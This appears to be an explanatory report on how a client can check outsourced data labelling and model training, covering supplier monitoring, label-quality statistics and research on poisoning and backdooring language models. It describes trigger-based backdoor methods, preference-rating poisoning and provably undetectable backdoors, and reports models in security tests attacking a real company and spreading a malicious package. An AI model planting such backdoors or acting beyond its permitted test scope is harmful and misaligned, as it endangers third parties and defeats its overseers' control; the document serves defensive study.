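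In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, a non-binding guidance document. They recommend recording where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, signing each authorised revision, encrypting the data and deleting it securely. They also suggest that clients consider asking dataset suppliers to certify formally that their data contain no known compromised material, though Firm A could honestly certify this without having checked its data.

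NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on supply-chain risk (SP 800-161) and continuous monitoring (SP 800-137). In the supply-chain guidance, NIST advises an organisation to identify its critical suppliers, write security requirements into their contracts, extend those requirements to subcontractors and keep assessing the suppliers while the contract runs. In the monitoring guidance, it advises an organisation to decide what to measure and how often, collect the results, respond to them and revise the plan. NIST wrote both mainly for federal agencies, so a private bank can choose whether to follow them.

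### What a client can monitor

Continuous monitoring means checking a provider repeatedly while it works, often enough for the risk involved. Some checks run every second and others once a quarter. The results are much more recent than those in a certificate, but the client has to know which risks to check for. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that automated dashboards can mislead a company that hasn't assessed its risks properly. For example, a dashboard might show that every laptop at a provider has an encrypted disk, but not that half the labellers work on their phones.

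Access logs record who opened which file, when and from where. If a labeller normally opens 60 loan files a day and one afternoon her account opens 2,000, somebody is probably copying them. Logs from the labelling tool can also show how labellers work. A labeller who spends eight seconds on each file and never scrolls past the cover sheet cannot have read the accounts. Checking these logs would catch the careless labeller from the earlier example, but not the bribed one if she took her time.

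The bank can also track label quality from week to week. If labellers suddenly start to disagree more often, firm A may have cut the time allowed for each file, changed its instructions or brought in new staff. The bank would still need to read some files to find out which.

Canary records are invented records that nobody has an honest reason to use outside the job. The bank might add ten files for companies that don't exist, each with its own email address, and give different files to firm A and firm B. If a message reaches one of those addresses, somebody has leaked the file, and the bank can tell from the address which firm had it. The bank learns little if no message arrives, because a thief may never write to anyone. Fake passwords are often better canaries, since thieves tend to test passwords quickly. A fake password planted in Cursor's stolen traces might have set off an alarm when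 the attacker tried it. The bank must remove its canaries before training so that the model doesn't learn from them.

Subcontractors, such as the cloud company where Fireworks' second breach began, also need monitoring. The bank can ask each provider to list the companies that will hold the bank's data and to give notice before the list changes.

### Ten malicious operators among 10,000

Suppose a large labelling firm has 10,000 operators, of whom 10 are malicious. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the honest ones. It would then flag about 9 malicious operators and 100 honest ones, so most of the people it flags would be honest.

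It will flag 9 of the 10 malicious operators. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 people. The firm therefore gets about 109 alerts, and the chance that any one of them points to a malicious operator is

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%.

A manager who dismissed everyone on the list would dismiss about 100 honest people and still miss one malicious operator. This happens because the base rate, the share of malicious people in the group, is only one in 1,000. Even a small error rate among the honest majority therefore produces far more false alerts than true ones.

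Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 19 alerts, of which 9 would be true. A second check could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the firm would expect about 8 malicious operators and 1 honest one to fail both. But two monitoring tools that both flag fast typing will make many of the same mistakes, so a person should do the second check by reading some of the operator's labels. Flagging only operators who fail both checks would also miss more of the malicious ones, about 2 of the 10.

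False alerts accumulate with repeated checks. If the software assesses each operator afresh every week and its mistakes are independent, about 41% of honest operators will trigger at least one alert within a year. In practice, mistakes tend to fall repeatedly on the same operators, which lowers this figure but is hardly fairer to them.

The detector's alerts are far more reliable when somebody already has grounds for suspicion. Firm A has only forty labellers. If the bank has good reason to think that one of them took a bribe, the same software would give an expected 0.9 true alerts and 0.39 false ones, so about 70% of alerts would be right.

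### Logs the provider writes

Firm A's own systems write most of the logs the bank would want. If firm A secretly used a program to guess the labels, it could also fake a log showing that forty experts spent six minutes on each file.

The bank can avoid part of this problem by keeping the loan files on its own storage and writing the access log itself. The log would show every file that firm A's accounts opened, but not who was using the accounts or what happened to a file after it reached firm A's machines. The bank could also have firm A send each entry in its own log as soon as the event happens, so that a later edit would make firm A's log differ from the bank's copy. Tamper-evident signed records reveal later edits more rigorously, but neither method helps if the entry was false when firm A first wrote it.

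Another option is to compare records that different people keep for different reasons. Firm A's payroll, its invoices and the bank's storage log should all roughly agree on how many hours the labellers worked. Forging all three consistently is possible but takes more effort, and usually more people, than forging one.

### The cost to the workers

More detailed monitoring means collecting more data about workers. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The workers allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that Mercor monitored contractors' machines and shared the results with clients. Hausfeld, one of the law firms that sued, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that monitoring software called Insightful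 took the screenshots on personal devices. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it complies with the law, but in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) it confirmed to its workers that the incident had affected their personal information.

The lawsuits concern the workers' privacy, but screenshots also put clients' data at risk. A screenshot taken while a labeller reads a loan file is another copy of that file. If firm A captured screens every few minutes, it would build up a second store of the bank's data, probably less well protected than the first, and the bank's access log would not record who viewed the screenshots.

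Scale AI faces similar accusations in Europe. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance trainers (The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, 2026). Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers had to pass repeated face checks. A French research group, DiPLab, found that the recordings were detailed enough to replay a whole session as a video. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026).

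A DiPLab researcher also said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even a worker who took no breaks or sleep would have only about seven minutes for each task. A provider that pays such bonuses encourages careless work, and recording every keystroke will not improve the answers.

Some monitoring is much less invasive. The labelling tool can record when a labeller opens a file, how far she scrolls and what she answers, without monitoring the rest of her computer. A firm can check identity when it hires someone and again when a login looks unusual. It can delete detailed records after a few weeks unless an investigation is open, though a fault discovered months later will then be harder to trace.

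### One testing firm for several AI companies

Clients also pay outsiders to test finished models, and the same questions apply to them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported that their models had broken into real systems during security tests that used an environment from the same company, Irregular. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, citing CNBC, reports that Irregular has about 35 employees.

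The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find hidden text. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither company knew. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

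The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-out. None of the three victims had contacted Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside evaluations were the biggest gap in the company's monitoring, because automated tools generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests were over. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test machines are isolated, and to watch each run as it happens.

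Meta learned of its own incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. An advantage of a shared supplier is that a fault one client discovers can lead to a warning for the others, but the supplier has to choose to give it. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular said that the three companies had met the same problem, but in August it declined to say whether any other clients had. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Google was on the firm's customer list, which doesn't mean that Google was affected.

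Companies hire outside testers to avoid assessing their own work. Irregular was independent of the three AI companies, but it tested all three companies' models, so the same mistake could affect every result. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious fault that three models share. If three testers make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.1%. If one tester uses the same set-up for all three models, the chance of missing the fault in all of them may be close to 10%, even though the public sees three favourable reports.

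Auditors can create the same problem. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms over six months, though Delve says customers may choose their own. If firm A and firm B both give the bank certificates from the same auditor, the bank should treat the second certificate as weaker evidence than it looks. The bank can ask each firm which auditor and compliance software it used.

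Contracts can deal with some of what remains. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the test environment's version and network settings. If a tester later finds a serious fault in an environment used for a client's tests, it would have to tell that client, even if the fault appeared during someone else's test. The client could also require the tester to check its old runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

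## Checking labels and prepared data

Even if the bank knows who opened each loan file and for how long, it doesn't know whether the labels are right. It has no answer key for the 100,000 files, or it would not have hired firm A. An officer who wants to check a label has to read the whole file again, which costs about as much as labelling it did. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, but that is only a rough guide to what a careful reader should have concluded, because a sound business can fail after a flood and a doubtful one can get lucky.

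Some labels can't be checked against any fact. For example, two careful raters may disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better.

### Hidden questions

The bank's officers can label a few hundred files themselves and mix them in with the rest, so that the labellers also label them without knowing which ones they are. These files should not come from the 2,000 acceptance-test files.

The mix of sound and doubtful hidden files affects how often a labeller can pass without reading them. Suppose the bank draws 20 of these files at random for each labeller and requires at least 18 right answers. A labeller who ticks "sound" every time will pass about 21% of the time if 80% of the pool is sound, but only about once in 5,000 tries if half of it is.

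Nobody will dispute the grading of hidden files with obvious answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Questions like these catch labellers who aren't reading, but a labeller who reads badly may still pass. The bribed labeller will also pass, unless some of the hidden files came through her broker. If the bank reuses hidden files, labellers may come to recognise them and share the answers.

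Screening can be expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to decide whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of examples from local students cost $68.75.

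### Several labels per file

A client can also have several people label each file and take the majority answer. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, for three times the price.

Now suppose two of the three paste the files into the same chatbot and submit its answers, and the chatbot is also right 90% of the time. Those two always agree, so they always form the majority, and accuracy falls back to 90%. The third labeller's work no longer affects the result, though the bank still pays for all three.

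The usual quality figures would improve. If there are two possible labels and two independent labellers are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of files, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The two who paste agree on 100%, which raises the average across the three pairs from 82% to 88%.

The bank can detect the copying by counting the hidden questions that both labellers get wrong. If each labeller gets about 10 of 100 wrong, two who work independently should both be wrong on about one, while two who paste the same answers will both be wrong on about ten.

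### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can also be high when nobody has read anything. Two labellers who each tick "sound" on a random 90% of files will agree on 82% of them, the same as the two honest labellers above. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of files on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two who tick at random, both pₒ and pₑ are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If half the files are sound, the honest pair also has a pₒ of 0.82, but its pₑ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.64.

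Kappa depends on the files as well as the labellers. If 90% of the files are sound, the same honest pair gets a kappa of only 0.39, so a bank that sets one minimum for every batch might reject good work on a batch with few doubtful loans. Kappa also measures agreement whether or not the labels are correct. Two labellers who paste the same chatbot's answers have a kappa of 1, and so do two who follow the same wrong instruction perfectly.

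### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting counts every labeller equally, though some are much better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each file's true label from the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat those guesses as true and work out how often each labeller calls a sound file doubtful and a doubtful file sound. Work out the overall share of sound files as well.
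3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each file is sound, giving more weight to labellers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the model has estimated that Anna is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, whichever the true label is. Half of all files are doubtful. Anna marks a file "doubtful", and Ben and Carla mark it "sound". The odds that it is doubtful are

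(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 8.4 to 1,

or about 89%. A majority vote would have gone the other way.

The method keeps separate rates for the two kinds of mistake, so it can also correct for a labeller who is merely strict. It needs enough labels from each person to estimate those rates, and the labellers must be better than chance overall. Otherwise it can produce the opposite of the correct labels, because the same votes are also consistent with everyone usually being wrong.

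It also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, given the true label. If two of three labellers paste their answers from the same chatbot, the first guess in step 1 matches the chatbot's answer on every file. Step 2 then estimates that the two who pasted never make mistakes and that the honest labeller is wrong 18% of the time. Step 3 gives her votes no weight. A firm that based bonuses on these estimates would reward the two who pasted.

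### AI-written labels

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much paid labelling AI now does. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 155 researchers answered between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. These are shares of researchers who noticed AI-written answers at least once, so they don't measure what share of the answers AI wrote.

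Two older estimates come closer to that. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both estimates concern crowdworkers who write text, so contracted experts may behave differently. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

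The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use. A label such as "sound" has no style, so speed would be the only one of these two signs available for the bank's files, and a labeller can hide it by waiting before she clicks. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that even for free text, nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones.

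Agreement checks may even favour labellers who paste in a chatbot's answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave 165 American crowdworkers texts from published studies to classify. Language models agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another, on both easy and hard tasks. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A client who kept only the labellers with the highest agreement might therefore keep those who used a chatbot and dismiss some who did the work themselves.

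If the program's labels are that good, the bank might be happy to have them. But it would want to pay only what the program's labels cost, and to know that buying three labels per file would not protect it from the program's mistakes. Hiring a second labelling firm would not help much if its staff used the same chatbot. The bank's best protection is to have its own officers read some of the files on computers without access to a chatbot.

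### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to use specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine describe a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, which they define as gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back by hiding their location.

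A former manager said that Scale did not verify the degrees clients had asked for, and that its staffing team had once added 800 spammers to the manager's group. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI writing. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents and interviews are good evidence that spam entered Scale's system, but much weaker evidence of how much of it reached Google.

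Scale also made mistakes when it tried to remove cheats. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the public documents Business Insider found in 2025 included a file called "move all cheating taskers" and others that named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

### Random inspection

The bank can also inspect firm A's finished work without looking into how firm A did it. If a fraction p of the items is bad, one random check misses the bad ones with probability 1 − p, and n random checks miss all of them with probability

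(1 − p)ⁿ

This works only if firm A can't predict which files the bank will read. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad item. If she recognises only half of them, p in the formula has to be halved.

| Case | Share of bad items | Random checks | Chance of missing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | 5% | 100 | 0.6% |
| The broker's false labels, checking all files | 400 of 100,000 | 100 | 67% |
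| The broker's false labels, checking only its files | 400 of 1,000 | 10 | 0.6% |
| Poisoned documents in a large dataset | 250 of 10 million | 10,000 | 78% |

Random inspection is therefore a good defence against carelessness. If 5% of labels are bad, checking about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the bank reads 100 randomly chosen files and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%.

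The second and third rows are about the crooked broker again, with about 400 doubtful loans among its 1,000 or so training files. Suppose a thief with the write key to the label store marks all 400 as sound. The bank will probably miss every false label if it checks 100 files chosen from the whole set, but will almost certainly find one if it reads ten of this broker's files. The bank doesn't know which broker is crooked, but it can read ten files from each. It could do the same for each labeller or each week of work. However, an attacker may have chosen a trigger that matches none of the bank's groups, such as an odd phrase in the accounts.

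The client's chance of detecting poisoning is much lower in the last row. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents without making a mistake still has a 78% chance of finding no poisoned documents. She would have to read about 120,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest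 model got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models, three for each set-up, including some extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

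The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended above 200, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

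This makes poisoned documents hard to find by sampling. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 13-billion-parameter model read about 260 million documents, and checking a random 10,000 of them without error would miss all 250 poisoned ones 99% of the time. With a larger dataset, an inspector would have to check more documents to have the same chance of finding a poisoned one, but the attacker would not have to add more.

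Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the kind of training the bank is buying. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

The pretraining result has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. The attacker also has to get the documents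 into the dataset, which may be harder than writing them. This is a real obstacle for an outsider posting on the web, but not for someone at firm A with a write key.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behaviour in an agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. The agent was meant to download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw a file path containing "anthropic". They poisoned only the first stage of training.

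With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger tested. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. In a single attempt, it did so about half the time. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, and an attacker with a more ambitious aim may need far more. But the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, and even the largest was small by current standards.

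If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, an inspector who reads 10,000 will see about ten poisoned documents but may not recognise them. In the most effective version of the attack, the rule appears in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The researchers planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. All the models had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. The attack aimed for a general bias without a trigger, and later training may have more chances to correct that kind of bias. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier work in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining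 data had effects that persisted through later training for three of four attack aims. How well the effects persist seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### Poison that no reader could recognise

Inspecting some datasets would fail even if the client read every item. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German and nothing else suspicious. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German.

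The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists that the original model had written for other users. Adding this clean data made the poison more effective. The model fine-tuned on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists cannot separate the task from the trigger, since every example contains both. Adding clean lists without "Michael" lets the model learn that the name makes the difference. The number-list version probably works only if the attacker starts from the same base model as the client, but the effect also appears in a simple image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly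 labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The white patch works like the broker's cover sheet. If the bank tested a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone, the model might behave well, and the backdoor would appear only after firm B mixed the batch with everyone else's honest labels. The bank should therefore run such tests on the full training set and keep a signed history of who supplied each part in case it has to remove one later.

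### Poisoned preference ratings

One common way to train on preference ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model that gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict which of two answers, y and z, a rater will pick:

P(rater prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If y scores two points more than z, for example, the model predicts that a rater will prefer y 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot to give answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

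A malicious rater can simply pick the worse answer. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few ratings she needs to change. They assume that the reward model computes its score from a fixed list of features. Let ζ₀ be the changes to the ratings in some planned attack, and let Φ be a table of how the two answers in each pair differ on each feature. Any other set of changes ζ produces the same reward model if

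Φζ = Φζ₀

The attacker can therefore look for the smallest ζ that satisfies this equation and keeps every rating within its possible range. When there are many more pairs than features, she has many solutions to choose from and may find one that takes far fewer flips. In the theory, she can change the probability of a rating by any amount, but a real rater can only choose one answer or the other, so real attacks may need more flips. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that needed to flip only a carefully chosen 0.3% of ratings.

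Preference data can also contain backdoors. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to some prompts and swapped their preferred and rejected answers. Under DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs made a small model comply with every harmful test request that contained the phrase. Poisoning a reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, even at 5%.

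The results changed when the researchers also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning examples. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 23, had no effect if the later DPO data were clean, but the attack succeeded completely when 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned too. Poisoning both stages also worked with a reward model, except on the smallest of the four models tested. A client that bought examples from one firm and ratings from another, and tested them separately, might pass both datasets and still end up with a backdoor.

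A constant number of poisoned examples was enough for the gibberish attack, but it isn't clear that the same is true of poisoned ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports that an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset's size. That result comes from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker wants to impose a whole pattern of behaviour on the model and so has to outweigh the honest ratings. A backdoor needs to work only on prompts with the trigger, which the honest ratings don't cover, and this probably explains much of the difference.

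Random inspection is weaker for ratings than for loan labels because honest raters often disagree. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists mistakes and a shortage of experts among the ordinary sources of noise. If a second rater disagrees with 25% of honest ratings and 75% of flipped ones, an attacker who flips 2% of the ratings raises overall disagreement only from 25% to 26%. The client would need second opinions on about 15,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of noticing, and would have to know the honest disagreement rate precisely. Grouping helps again, because disagreement would be close to 75% among prompts that contain the trigger phrase, but the client would have to think of grouping by that phrase. Tests on the finished model can sometimes recover such a trigger.

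### Paying for honest work without an answer key

Peer prediction schemes pay labellers according to how their answers compare with other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005. The aim is to make careful, honest work pay best for each labeller, as long as the others also work honestly.

Paying labellers for agreement doesn't achieve this. If most loans are sound, two labellers can earn the full bonus by ticking "sound" every time. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013. Two labellers label one shared file, and each also labels other files that the partner doesn't see. They gain a point if they agree on the shared file and lose a point if their answers on two unshared files, one from each labeller, match.

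Suppose half the files are sound and both labellers read carefully enough to be right 90% of the time. Their labels match on 82% of shared files and 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns an average of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 points. If both always tick "sound", they gain a point and lose it again. A labeller who guesses while her partner works honestly also earns nothing on average, so she does best by reading as long as 0.32 points is worth more to her than the effort.

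The scheme depends on several assumptions:

- Labellers get their information only from the files and don't coordinate their answers.
- Their mistakes are independent, and each labeller's answers are better than chance.
- The files are similar enough for the match on unrelated files to be a fair measure of luck.
- Each labeller expects the others to work honestly.

Collusion defeats the first two. If both labellers paste from the same chatbot, they agree on every shared file and match on about half the unrelated ones. They earn 0.50 points each, over 50% more than the honest pair, for almost no work. They could earn about the same without a chatbot by agreeing to mark companies whose names begin with A to M as sound and the rest as doubtful.

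Labellers can do this without planning to. If everyone at firm A is short of time and judges files by the cover sheet, their answers will agree closely, and they will earn more under the scheme than two people who read the accounts. A careful newcomer would lose money because her answers would differ from her partners'.

Firm A can make collusion harder by pairing labellers at random and keeping the pairs secret, but this doesn't help if they all use the same chatbot. Mixing in hidden questions with larger rewards works better, because the bank's officers have read the files those questions are about. A bonus of a few dollars won't stop the bribed labeller if the broker pays her more.

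## What testing a delivered model can and cannot show

If the checks on the data all miss the bribed labeller's false labels, the bank gets another chance to notice them when firm B delivers the model. The bank can run the model as often as it likes, which takes much less work than rereading 100,000 files.

### Accuracy on unseen files

The bank's 2,000 test files give it good evidence about one thing, the model's accuracy on similar files. If the model labels 1,900 of the test files correctly, that accuracy is very probably between 94% and 96%. Firm B can't fake this result if it has never seen the test files, and the bank doesn't have to believe anything firm B says about the training.

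But a model can score well and still have a backdoor, as the road-sign networks in *BadNets* did. The bank also learns little from the score about how firm B made the model. Suppose three epochs on all the files would give 96.5%, but firm B runs one epoch on half of them and gets 95.5%. Both scores pass the 95% threshold. To recognise the reduced training, the bank would need to know what score full training gives, and it could hardly find that out without paying someone else to do the full training.

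### vTune's planted markers

A provider might even skip the training. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024) consider a firm that claims to fine-tune a model for each customer but sends everyone the same base model. They propose that the client plant a small, harmless backdoor by adding a few unusual examples to the training data, then check whether the delivered model has learned them.

Zhang and colleagues added as few as 1,600 tokens to the training data and needed at most ten queries to check a model. They got p-values of around 10⁻⁴⁵, where the p-value is the probability that a model trained without the markers would do at least as well by chance. For example, if such a model had a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing each planted answer, it would produce ten out of ten with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The method typically cost between $1 and $3 on popular fine-tuning services.

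The bank's model can only answer "sound" or "doubtful", so each marker would give less evidence. The bank could invent 20 companies, toss a coin to choose each one's label, and add enough copies of their files to the training set for a model to memorise them. A model that had never seen these files would have about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels.

The markers may also reveal that firm B left out some data. If each marker had its own file and firm B trained on a random half of the files, the model would learn about ten markers and match about half of the rest by chance, so the bank would expect about 15 matches. But if firm B spotted the invented companies, it could keep all their files and drop real ones. A model might also memorise the markers as well in one epoch as in three. Twenty matches would therefore show that firm B trained a model on the markers, but not how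 long it trained, how many real files it used or what else it added.

### Black-box and white-box tests

In a black-box test, the client can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while in a white-box test it can also inspect the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers can run only black-box tests because they never receive the weights. The bank receives its model from firm B, so it can run both.

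*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test of either kind can find every backdoor.

Their example is also a bank, which hires a firm called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank checks the model's accuracy on data that Snoogle has not seen. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount. It can sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. Unlike the crooked broker's backdoor, which anyone can use by copying the cover sheet, Snoogle's works only with its secret key.

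#### The definition of undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains a model h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. With the two answers written as 1 and −1, this means

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Now let h be a model from the honest training procedure, and let A be any test that outputs 1 if it finds a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

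|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting similar to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A can only query the model in the definition of black-box undetectability, but also has the weights in the white-box definition.

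An accuracy check is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must score almost exactly as well as an honestly trained one.

### Any model, if the client can only query it

Under the black-box theorem, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. A computer can easily calculate these functions but can't feasibly reverse them, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

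The proof uses digital signatures. Snoogle starts with an honest model and adds a check for whether part of the input is a valid signature made with Snoogle's private key. If it is, the model gives the answer Snoogle has chosen. Otherwise it gives its original answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Secure signature schemes make this infeasible, so even a billion test applications would not reveal the backdoor.

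The input must have room for a signature. That might rule out a form with five short fields, but a loan file with scanned accounts has plenty of space.

An applicant who buys several cleaned profiles can't use them to work out how to clean another one, so Snoogle's customers have to keep paying. Retraining may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and isn't changed by gradient descent, the standard training method.

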